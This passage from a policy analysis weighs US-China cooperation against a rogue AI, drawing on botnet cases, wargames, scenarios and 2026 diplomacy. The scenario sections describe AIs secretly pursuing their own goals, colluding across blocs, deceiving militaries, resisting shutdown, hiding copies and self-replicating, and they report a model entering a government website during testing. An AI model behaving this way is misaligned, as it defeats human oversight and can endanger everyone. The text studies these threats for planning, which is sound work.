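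Cooperation with China, whose .cn addresses appeared on the worm's list from the second version on, was easier than the members had feared. Once a local holiday was over, the Chinese authorities quickly agreed to block the addresses, and according to some analysts they took over ones that already had owners, without checking first. But China used its own servers to collect data on computers trying to reach its addresses. Sharing those data with the Americans became a source of conflict, and China withheld information that could reveal which networks were vulnerable.

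The author responded with a new version, which appeared four days after the group announced itself on 12 February and could receive updates without contacting a listed address. A further version, found later that month, generated 50,000 addresses a day under more than 100 national registries. Each infected computer tried only 500 of them, so an address the group failed to block would reach about 1% of computers on a given day. If the author had obtained one address every day for a month, about 26% of computers would have found at least one. This version could also pass updates directly between infected computers, which blocking addresses could not prevent.

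The group had less than three weeks to recruit the other registries before the new list took effect on 1 April. Some registries said they needed a court order, a few said their national law forbade the request, and one accused ICANN of threatening it, but the vast majority joined. In the meantime, the group missed two or three addresses through human error, and nearly a million computers received the new version. On 1 April the blocking worked and nothing happened.

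Most members say the group achieved its main goal, because the author never used the network for a major attack. The only known use came that April, when some infected computers received software for sending spam and selling fake virus protection. But the author may simply have lost interest or feared arrest, and the Rendon Group acknowledges that the author did not seem to have tried very hard. The members' success is therefore weaker evidence than it looks about how cooperation would fare against a determined opponent.

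The group could not clean the infected computers. A year after the malware first appeared, between 5 and 13 million computers still carried one of its two earliest versions, many of them in Asia and Brazil. People using unlicensed copies of Windows were less likely to install the patch. When the report appeared, nobody had publicly identified who wrote the malware.

ICANN (2010) described a containment period of nearly a year. The partners grew tired of the arrangement, though no event ended it. Almost all the national registries agreed to continue through 2009, but some then said they would no longer block addresses for the newest version. Volunteers did most of the work, and several described exhaustion.

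The US government stayed largely outside. Members complained that the group gave officials information but rarely got any back. Several still thought that Washington should support such groups rather than lead them, because American leadership would politicise international cooperation. China's quick agreement fits this view. The request came through technical organisations and concerned meaningless addresses, so agreeing did not look like a concession to a rival.

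The work on Conficker also drew people away from other threats. Asked whether the security community could have handled two such threats at once, one member said it had already failed to: "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker." Zeus was a family of programs that stole banking passwords, and its later history shows how rivalry between states can help criminals.

### Cybercriminals in Russia

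The first version of Conficker did not infect computers set to a Ukrainian keyboard layout. Some analysts suspected that its author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking local law. Attacking only foreigners is an easy way for a criminal to avoid prosecution, because the local police have no victims in their jurisdiction and the victims' own police have no authority in the criminal's country.

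GameOver Zeus, a version of Zeus that appeared around September 2011, had infected between 500,000 and 1 million computers by 2014, about a quarter of them in the United States. The FBI put the losses at more than $100 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. The network was hard to shut down because the infected computers received commands from one another instead of from a central server.

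In June 2014 the FBI and police from 11 other countries, including Ukraine, took control of the network. A court order let them redirect the infected computers to substitute servers, and security companies supplied much of the technical help. Russia was not listed as a participant. On the same day the Justice Department unsealed a 14-count indictment against a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, whom it accused of running the network from Russia. Kopytoff (2014) reported in *Hacker ring dismantled after stealing $100 million* that Bogachev was still at large.

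The United States offered $3 million for information leading to Evgeniy Bogachev's arrest in 2015 and sanctioned him in 2016, but there is no public record of Russia arresting him. Russia's constitution forbids handing over its citizens to other countries. In 2015 the Dutch security company Fox-IT reported that someone had used his botnet, GameOver Zeus, to search computers in Georgia, Turkey and Ukraine for government secrets. This suggests, but does not prove, that Russian intelligence may have received something in return for leaving him alone.

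The coalition did not need Russian help to break up the botnet, but it could not reach the man it held responsible. A rogue AI would be both the network and its operator, so if a coalition broke up its copies in 12 countries, the copies in the 13th could start again.

The case of REvil, a ransomware gang, shows that a state can stop sheltering criminals, at least for a time. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In July 2021 REvil attacked Kaseya, an American software company, and through it reached thousands of other businesses. President Biden urged President Putin by phone to act against such gangs. In January 2022 Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses and arrested 14 people. According to Red Hot Cyber, the FSB said it acted at the request of American authorities.

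The shared information led to action, a large step beyond what had happened with Bogachev. The action also came while Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, and the Kremlin may have hoped to gain something from Washington in return. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and SecurityWeek reported that the invasion soon raised doubts about whether the suspects would be prosecuted. In April a Russian official said that Washington had closed the two governments' channel for discussing cybercrime.

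The prosecutions moved slowly, and only eight of the 14 faced charges in court, for financial crimes rather than REvil's ransomware attacks. Four received prison sentences in October 2024, of four and a half to six years according to CyberScoop. The other four received five years in June 2025, but the court released them immediately because they had already spent long enough in detention. The Record's *Russia releases REvil members after convictions for payment card fraud* (2025) notes that Russia has reportedly relied more on cybercriminals for espionage since the war began.

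Russia held the suspects and the evidence throughout, so the change happened mainly because it no longer had its reasons for helping, not because it had become less able to help. A Chinese or American promise to deny a rogue AI access to chips could weaken in the same way if a crisis over Taiwan began a month after it was made.

### The cases on the five-step scale

| Case | Closest relation | Most distant relation | What ended the closest relation |
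|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Nationalists and Communists, 1937–45 | Parallel, with some shared supplies | Hostile, from 1939 in places and openly in January 1941 | Competition for territory, while the common enemy was still strong |
| United States and Soviet Union, 1941–45 | Pooled for supplies | Hostile before June 1941, when the Soviet Union supplied Germany | The enemy's defeat |
| United States and Russia in Syria, from 2015 | Deconflicted; the plan for pooling failed | Hostile through partners on the ground | The pooling plan ended with the truce; deconfliction continued |
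| Conficker, 2008–10 | Pooled for blocking addresses | Idle, where registries declined or dropped out | Fatigue and cost, and only in part |
| GameOver Zeus, 2014 | Idle | Possibly hostile, if Russian intelligence used the botnet | No cooperation began |
| REvil, 2021–25 | Parallel, with shared information | Idle | The invasion of Ukraine |

Of these cases, rivals pooled resources only against Germany and Conficker. In both, the enemy was already harming each partner directly, and neither had to rely on the other for evidence of the threat. Islamic State and REvil either harmed one rival much less than the other or did less harm than the rivals feared from each other. But China's Nationalists and Communists did not pool resources in 1941, even though Japan was doing enormous harm to both, so shared danger cannot be the only condition.

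The Chinese parties also wanted to govern the same country, and every village one organised was lost to the other. American trucks posed little threat to the United States, and a registry gave up nothing by blocking a meaningless address. In both successful cases, the partners shared things that would be of limited use against them later, and withheld the bomb in one case and the infection data in the other. This suggests that a planner could more reasonably count on a rival to repair software and screen its cloud customers than to give access to its best models.

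It also helped if each side could check the other's contribution. Each could see whether a truck had arrived, and anyone could test whether an address was blocked. The joint centre in Syria, however, depended on the behaviour of the Syrian government and dozens of rebel groups, which neither Washington nor Moscow fully controlled. Governments that promised to restrain their own AI companies would be easier to hold to account than the parties in Syria, but harder to hold to account than a registry that blocks addresses.

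Five cases are too few to separate these conditions, since low exposure and easy checking occurred together in both successes. Most of the evidence comes from human enemies. Germany had borders, could not move its army into an Allied country unnoticed, and eventually surrendered. Conficker is closer to a rogue AI because it copied itself, but a person had to write each of its five versions, and that person stopped after less than five months. An AI that could write its own new versions might change faster and not stop.

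The comparison looks worst for the defenders on speed. Roosevelt took four and a half months to extend Lend-Lease to the Soviet Union after the German invasion, and Russia arrested REvil members six months after the attack on Kaseya. The Conficker group was the quickest, but it took more than ten weeks to organise. By late December, before the group had begun, the worm was already on at least a million computers.

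## Exercises and written scenarios

None of the enemies in these cases could rewrite itself in minutes, so researchers have also studied invented crises. In a tabletop exercise, people take roles such as president or head of an AI company and decide how to respond to a crisis. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice. In a written scenario, the writers make every decision.

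Exercises can reveal options that planners have overlooked and disputes that real officials would probably run into, but not how likely an outcome is. If the American and Chinese teams fight in half of the games, that may be because of the players, the rules or the facilitator, so the result should not be read as an estimate of the chance of war.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency

The exercise closest to the question of joint defence comes from RAND. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which a total of 50 players acted as senior members of the National Security Council advising the president. About a third of the players were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts.

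In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second round, set a week later, the government has learned that AI agents under nobody's control carried out the attack and are spreading through networks worldwide.

The players' approach to China depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with Beijing to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it. Players therefore asked for faster ways to attribute an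 attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

Once they knew the attacker was an AI, players in all four sessions said cooperation with China would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 may partly provide this. But they wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency, too. None of the capabilities RAND listed as a result of the sessions involves Chinese compute. The players wanted Beijing to communicate and to help contain the AI, and expected to rely on American companies for technical expertise.

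The exercise's design made cooperation look easier than it would be. Nobody played China, so China could not refuse or bargain. The facilitators also settled attribution between rounds, whereas a real government might still be arguing about the evidence after a week. The exercise therefore matched the case in the two-government game described earlier where a government is certain of the threat and needs the least trust in its rival.

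Robot Insurgency is one of a series of scenarios. Girven, who works on the series at RAND, counted 52 sessions of nine scenarios in the first year or so, and RAND now puts the total in the hundreds. China plays a different part in other scenarios. In Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (2025), China announces a $200 billion project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work, within a year. At the same time, an American company claims to have built it already, so players start the scenario in a race with China.

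### Intelligence Rising

The board game Intelligence Rising has a longer published record. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues drew on 43 games that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included AI experts.

Two teams usually play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams can keep some moves secret. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

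The teams typically formed two national blocs. The Chinese government and its company often acted as a single player, while American companies frequently acted without telling their government. In quite a few games, the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from completing the most advanced AI. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan mainly for compute and seized the chip factories.

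Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly, even though players portrayed Beijing as at least as careful about AI safety as Washington. When a game did produce one, the facilitator could ask each party in private whether it would comply or cheat, and usually at least one cheated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often depends on the two states first guaranteeing each other's autonomy. Without that guarantee, the state that is behind may see its rival's success as a threat to its existence.

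These results are more relevant to a race than to a joint defence, because the players have no rogue AI to fight. The risk of losing control appears mainly as a dice roll at the end, which determines whether the finished system is safe. Until then the teams compete against one another, and the designers call the game implicitly zero-sum.

### AI 2027 and the deal between the two blocs' AIs

The best-known written scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), does include a rogue AI, and rivalry between the blocs plays a large part in the disaster. An AI at a fictional American company, OpenBrain, takes over the work of AI research and secretly pursues its own goals. *AI 2027* gives China about 12% of the world's AI compute and the United States about 70%, both close to the later chip counts.

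AI 2027 also gives a rough estimate of how much compute a government could command. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to bring American compute together in OpenBrain's project, which then has 50% of the world total. Another 20% of the world total is also in American hands, but it is scattered among small clusters, runs critical services or is too hard to secure. On these figures, Washington could direct about five-sevenths of American compute, and only with the companies' cooperation.

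In the other ending, OpenBrain races ahead. China falls three months behind and offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the president agrees with them.

In 2028 the leading Chinese AI infers from what it would do itself that its American counterpart is manoeuvring for power. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains more control over weapons and factories. In 2029 they propose a peace deal in which both countries replace their AI systems with a common successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The two AIs design it to serve themselves, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

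This ending reverses the compute-ratio argument. The two governments have pooled their compute under an agreed plan with international monitoring, but the chips run software that works against their owners. As in EleutherAI's model, counting chips by owner would not reveal the danger.

Two such AIs might not trust each other. *AI 2027 Response* argues that an AI's values may be so entangled with the rest of its network that it could not reliably copy them into a successor. The two AIs might then prefer to fight. The agents that Wijk investigated did collude, but they did so inside one company and without having to bargain across a border. Collusion between the blocs' AIs is a coherent possibility, but there is no direct evidence for it yet.

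### Scenarios in which the AI escapes

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent variant of *AI 2027*, starts with many rogue AIs of modest ability instead of a single powerful one. They begin to spread in mid-2026, after a developer publishes the weights of a model that can copy itself, and number about 100,000 by November. Governments cannot remove them all without closing most data centres, which would cost too much.

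At first the blocs defend themselves separately. American AI systems help America's allies hunt rogue AIs, and Chinese systems help China's partners. The blocs also make the problem worse, because about a fifth of the rogue AIs come from states that wanted deniable cyberweapons. China steals an advanced American model, the United States responds with more autonomous hacking agents, and the stolen model soon spreads to criminals too.

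The constant crises eventually create enough political support for the two powers to cooperate. The story ends with two "half-worlds" of equal political weight, under AI systems bound by a treaty. In this story the threat is visible early and repeatedly hurts both blocs, while in *AI 2027* the AI hides until resistance is hopeless. The two historical cases of pooling, against Germany and Conficker, also involved a visible, shared threat.

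The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has also revised its picture of escape. In the original's more hopeful ending, OpenBrain's rogue AI, Agent-4, lets its developers shut it down. In the sequel, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Agent-4 resists. Kokotajlo concedes in his comments on the sequel that Agent-4's compliance in the original was a flaw.

In the sequel, Agent-4 expects to be shut down and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. China's leading AI examines the copy and secretly joins forces with it. The American and Chinese governments later stop running Agent-4, but by then it has hidden copies in small data centres around the world. It publishes its weights and offers its services to dozens of other governments, telling them that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. More than a dozen, including Russia,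 India and Brazil, begin to use it.

Washington responds by sanctioning any country that harbours Agent-4 and offering a share in 15% of American compute to countries that open their data centres to inspectors. If the United States had 70% of the world's compute, as in *AI 2027*, that 15% would be about 10% of the world total, almost as much as China's 12%. Keeping smaller countries from sheltering the AI could therefore use nearly as much compute as China could have added to the defence.

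The crisis ends with a bargain among three AIs. China's AI and Agent-4 get three-quarters of outer space, and an AI loyal to the United States gets the rest. Governments also sign a public treaty, and to enforce it they have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months. Kokotajlo found the events a little too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs.

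### Playing AI 2027

Those exercises let players depart from the written story. Adler describes one in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*. About a dozen people took roles such as the US president, and Adler played the AI. Each 30-minute round represented a few months. The scenario fixed the speed of AI progress, but dice set the AI's values, and in Adler's game they produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

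Another game was held in Washington, with former government officials among the players. According to one player's account, the AI went conspicuously rogue, and the players shut it down internationally by unplugging all the servers. But this took months, and by then a very capable copy was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone, and they considered the game lost.

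The account does not describe how the American and Chinese players reached agreement, so rivalry may or may not explain the delay. The players also made the mistake of switching off the lawful AI systems that might have fought the rogue one. Rivals can cooperate fully on a shutdown and still lose if they keep nothing running for defence. However, the defeat was the players' own judgement, since they stopped before the hidden copy had done anything.

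Two other games varied which government was worried about AI. In the first, the players made Washington more alarmed and more competent than they expected it to be in reality. Washington led an international pause, and the humans won easily. China made a counterproposal, but even partners such as Brazil were too afraid of opposing the United States to support it. In the second, Beijing was the alarmed and competent government while the other players behaved as expected, and the AIs won easily. The United States was ahead and unwilling to stop, and China had little to offer it.

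One game of each kind is very little evidence. The second game began only about nine months before superintelligence, and Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. But the difference in leverage is plausible given the chip counts, because the side with most of the compute can offer its rival a share in a race the rival is losing, while the side with little compute has nothing equivalent to offer.

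The AI 2027 team now argues for such an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the team recommended a deal among all the major powers, so that developing superintelligence would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The team has also explained that 2027 was the year it thought most likely for superhuman AI when it published the scenario, not its median forecast.

The most obvious danger for such a deal is cheating. The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would stay hidden and progress fast enough to win, and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader replied that China would gain from signing and cheating even if its secret project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States. A low chance of outright victory therefore does not remove the problem of relative gains.

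### How far the designs decided the results

The table compares what happened to the two blocs' resources. In the written scenarios, every outcome was the writer's choice, so the last column gives the assumption that mattered most.

| Exercise or scenario | What happened to the blocs' resources | What the design contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | Players wanted to work with China against a rogue AI, but to confront it if it was the attacker | No Chinese team, and certain attribution in the second round |
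| Intelligence Rising | Mostly kept apart, often used against each other at the end | Separate national teams and no rogue AI to fight |
| Washington game | AI servers switched off internationally | Very fast AI progress and an unmistakable warning |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Kept apart, then pooled under a treacherous AI | Both blocs' AIs are hostile and able to make a binding deal |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Parallel defence and cyberwar, then a treaty | Early, visible harm to both blocs |
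| 2026 sequel to *AI 2027* | Used against each other, then mostly shut down under a treaty | Agent-4 can win over China's AI and other governments |

One objection is that such exercises reproduce their designers' beliefs, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede much of it. The same people designed and ran the games and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. They had completed written records for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI risk. None of the 35 games with a recorded location was in China.

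They reply that the findings are useful if readers keep these limits in mind. A colleague who had not run any of the games led the review, and the facilitators listed their observations separately before comparing them. They would also like other teams to build their own games, so researchers can see which results recur. RAND's reply is more modest, since Girven describes the aim as preparedness, not prediction.

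Kokotajlo and colleagues say they did not aim for a particular ending. They repeatedly asked what would happen next, and they threw the story away and started again many times. This protects against working backwards from a conclusion, but every answer still came from the same people's beliefs. The 2026 sequel's author tried two endings without the AIs' private bargain, found problems with both, and ended up close to one of the original endings. He could not tell whether this reflected "a lack of imagination on my part" or a real feature of the problem.

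The results that deserve the most weight are therefore those that an exercise's design did not build in. RAND's scenario left players free to treat China only as a danger, yet all four groups asked for a channel to Beijing. Their requests do not show how Beijing would respond. A better test would do three things that none of these exercises did together: put American and Chinese officials in separate rooms, leave the attacker's identity in doubt, and make each side commit compute before it knew what the other had done.

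## What the American and Chinese governments have done

American and Chinese officials discussed AI incidents in meetings in 2026, though they had no rogue AI to respond to. They have agreed to warn each other about such incidents. In the same months, both governments tightened their controls on the technology they would have to share in a joint defence.

### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

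Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and agreed on the first limit on AI between their countries' leaders, affirming that people, not machines, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provides for no inspections, and neither government had said it wanted to hand that decision to software. It could still help in a rogue AI crisis, because if the AI sent one country false warnings of a missile attack, a person would have to believe them before anyone launched a nuclear weapon in reply.

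Officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI more broadly, but no second round followed before Biden left office. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, announced afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, but he did not give a date, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

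US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he did not think the United States and China would be holding AI talks if China were leading in AI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would write its own practices and values into the rules and then spread them to the world. If he is right, American interest in the talks depends on being ahead and could fade if China caught up.

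On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Bessent and He both work mainly on economic policy, and Xinhua described the exchanges as part of consultations on trade (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). If their offices ran the alert system, they would still have to pass warnings to the people who defend networks and command forces.

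Xi came to Washington for a state visit a few days later. Sputnik's *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He also wanted them to work together to prevent the misuse of AI and keep it under human control. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more. But *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said during the visit that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

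### The American and Chinese texts

The White House published its account of what the two governments had agreed in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). Their passages on AI are a few sentences long and nearly identical. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed them together.

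| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI | AI |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Its subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

The names differ mostly because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general. The White House reported that both leaders had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. An official who took the term in researchers' usual sense, AI far better than people, might conclude that a hacking program of ordinary ability was not an SI incident and did not need reporting. The two governments could easily prevent this by agreeing on a definition.

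Neither passage promises compute, commits the two governments to joint operations against an AI, or gives either country access to the other's models, data centres or records. The agreement therefore gives planners in either country no grounds for counting the other's chips towards the defence.

The Chinese text records closer cooperation on drugs. Police and drug agencies from the two countries had recently worked together on several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and had caught dozens of suspects. This shows that the two governments can run joint operations despite their rivalry and are willing to publicise them. But a drug case reveals much less about a country's defences than a search of its networks would. According to the text, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This could matter as much as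 the AI channel if one side mistook a rogue AI's attack for the other's.

### What November added

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel so that either could promptly report a serious incident involving its own models.

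The duty Bessent described would not clearly apply if a government detected a rogue AI on its networks but did not know whose model it was. It also would not apply if China discovered that an American model had escaped, although a warning about that escape might be the most useful one Washington could receive.

Beijing has described the arrangement in more general terms. Shi and Liu (2026) covered the speech for the state news agency Xinhua in *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*. They reported that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but did not mention model testing or the alert channel. In October, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry's Mao Ning when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Mao told him to ask the responsible department, according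 to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent had said that their meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may regard it as the promised exchange, though a conversation between presidents would not have settled the technical details.

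The meeting did produce one reported agreement. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both that people must be involved in "any military decisions" that an AI makes and that no major military operation may start without a person involved. The first version would cover a program that blocks an attack on a military network, but the second probably would not.

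In a fight with a rogue AI, the broad version might require an officer to approve each defensive move against software that acts in seconds. Under the narrow version, automated defences could keep working, and a person would decide only on larger steps, such as disabling a foreign data centre. The narrow version would also give each government some reassurance that the other's machines would not start a war because of misleading evidence. But neither government could easily check what the other's military software did without human approval.

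### What would count as an incident

In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify for the alert system or what a notification would contain. EconoTimes found in mid-November that these rules were still missing, and that the governments had not made public who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without such rules, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

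A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models, during internal training and testing, had entered non-public parts of an Australian government website for health statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Suppose the website had belonged to the Chinese government. If the threshold were physical harm or loss of control, Washington could reasonably have stayed silent. If it were any unauthorised entry into a foreign government's systems, Washington would have had to call Beijing and admit that an American company's AI had broken in.

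A low threshold would produce many embarrassing calls about minor events. A high one would leave the channel unused until the first real emergency, when the other side would have no experience to help it judge whether the caller was telling the truth. That experience could be worth a great deal. Let *r* be the probability, before any call, that an attack on China comes from a rogue AI rather than from the American government. Let *t* be the chance that Washington would report a rogue AI if there really was one, and *f* the chance that it would tell the same story to disguise its own attack. After the call, Beijing should put the probability of a rogue AI at

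*r* × *t* ÷ (*r* × *t* + (1 − *r*) × *f*).

With invented values of 10% for *r*, 80% for *t* and 40% for *f*, the call raises the probability only from 10% to 18%. In the two-government game described earlier, with an exposure cost of 100, Beijing would then hold back even if it were sure that Washington would join. If years of accurate reports, including embarrassing ones, had instead convinced Beijing that Washington would lie in only 5% of such cases, the same call would raise the probability to 64%. Beijing would then have reason to join if it thought Washington was at least 53% likely to join too.

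The two governments could start building such a record with incidents that are already public. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests beginning with non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could slow even that. Sharing such information is safe, but it would do little to lower *f*, because a government that planned to lie in a crisis could share it too.

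### Controls on chips and models

The United States kept tightening its chip controls while it prepared for the Shenzhen meeting. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department announced new limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, which he called Nvidia's second-tier chip, remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence. He added that Chinese companies had ordered few of them as China tried to develop its own chips.

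These limits reduce the compute that Chinese companies could use for defence. Much of the lost compute is American-designed hardware, on which the two countries could most easily run the same programs. An American planner may find this loss acceptable, since others can still use the chips and China's contribution was uncertain. The limits could also make it harder for a rogue AI to rent compute. To keep out Chinese customers, data-centre operators must check who their customers are, and those checks might expose an AI renting through a false company.

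By mid-November, Washington had also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine partner countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that when a journalist asked Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the coming summit, she replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it. She also said that the two sides were still in contact about the summit.

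China has begun to restrict exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, AI agents and computing clusters. The draft would apply to installing a restricted Chinese model overseas, but not to offering it to foreigners through a website or app. It exempts technology that is already public. The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

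In a crisis, these rules would make some kinds of help easier to give than others. A Chinese company could answer American engineers' questions through an online service, or point them to a model whose weights it had already published. It might need a licence from Beijing to install a restricted defensive model in an American data centre. The limits of 16 November could restrict an American company from lending computing time to Chinese defenders. Both governments could grant exceptions, but officials would have to arrange them during the emergency unless they had prepared them beforehand.

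### How each side describes the other's AI

American officials have repeatedly named China as the main danger in AI. In June, Bessent called the prospect of China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). After Shenzhen, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said people were using them in cyberattacks. In an earlier White House memo, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese organisations of stealing advanced AI from American companies on an "industrial" scale (Axios, 2026, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*).

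If states unite against the greatest threat, as Walt's theory holds, a government that ranks dangers this way would do little for joint defence. However, Bessent was the dialogue's main American sponsor throughout these months. He evidently sees no contradiction between racing China and exchanging warnings with it, and presents the American lead as the best protection against Chinese models. Some of the language was also probably meant for an American audience.

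Chinese officials have complained more about American restrictions and exclusive groupings than about American models. They have also shown suspicion of other American technology. For example, China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about hidden controls in its chips. Lonergan adds that Beijing judges the dangers of AI partly by how they could affect the Communist Party's hold on power. That could make Chinese leaders take a rogue AI very seriously, since the party could not control it. It could also lead them to suspect a foreign plot if the AI spread political messages in China, or to keep quiet about an escape that made the party look weak.

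### The measures on the five-step scale

The five-step scale describes conduct in a crisis, so peacetime measures fit it only loosely. The table places each measure according to the conduct it would make easier.

| Measure | Closest step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement, November 2024 | Deconflicted | Lowers the risk that a false alarm leads to a nuclear strike |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Parallel, with shared information | Could spread testing methods, if the two sides exchange real findings |
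| Incident channel | Parallel, with shared information | Could carry warnings, once it has staff and rules |
| Planned military memorandum | Deconflicted | Could help each military recognise that the other is not attacking |
| Shenzhen understanding | Deconflicted | Could keep automated weapons from escalating a clash |
| American limits, 16 November 2026 | Idle | Keep Chinese users and American-controlled compute apart |
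| China's draft export controls | Idle | Could keep restricted models out of foreign data centres |
| Alleged theft of American models | Hostile | Would use a crisis, or the talks, to gain on the other side |

No measure reaches the top step, pooling. The measures that come closest depend on work that the governments have not shown they have done. For example, if the incident channel never gets staff, it will add nothing to existing diplomatic lines.

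### Competing readings of the talks

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the talks are confidence-building measures, not arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps by which rivals show each other more of what they are doing, so that an accident is less likely to become a war. The talks do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two countries, or provide any means of verification or enforcement. By that standard, the talks would succeed, even without promises of compute, if a frightened official in one capital called the other and received a believable answer.

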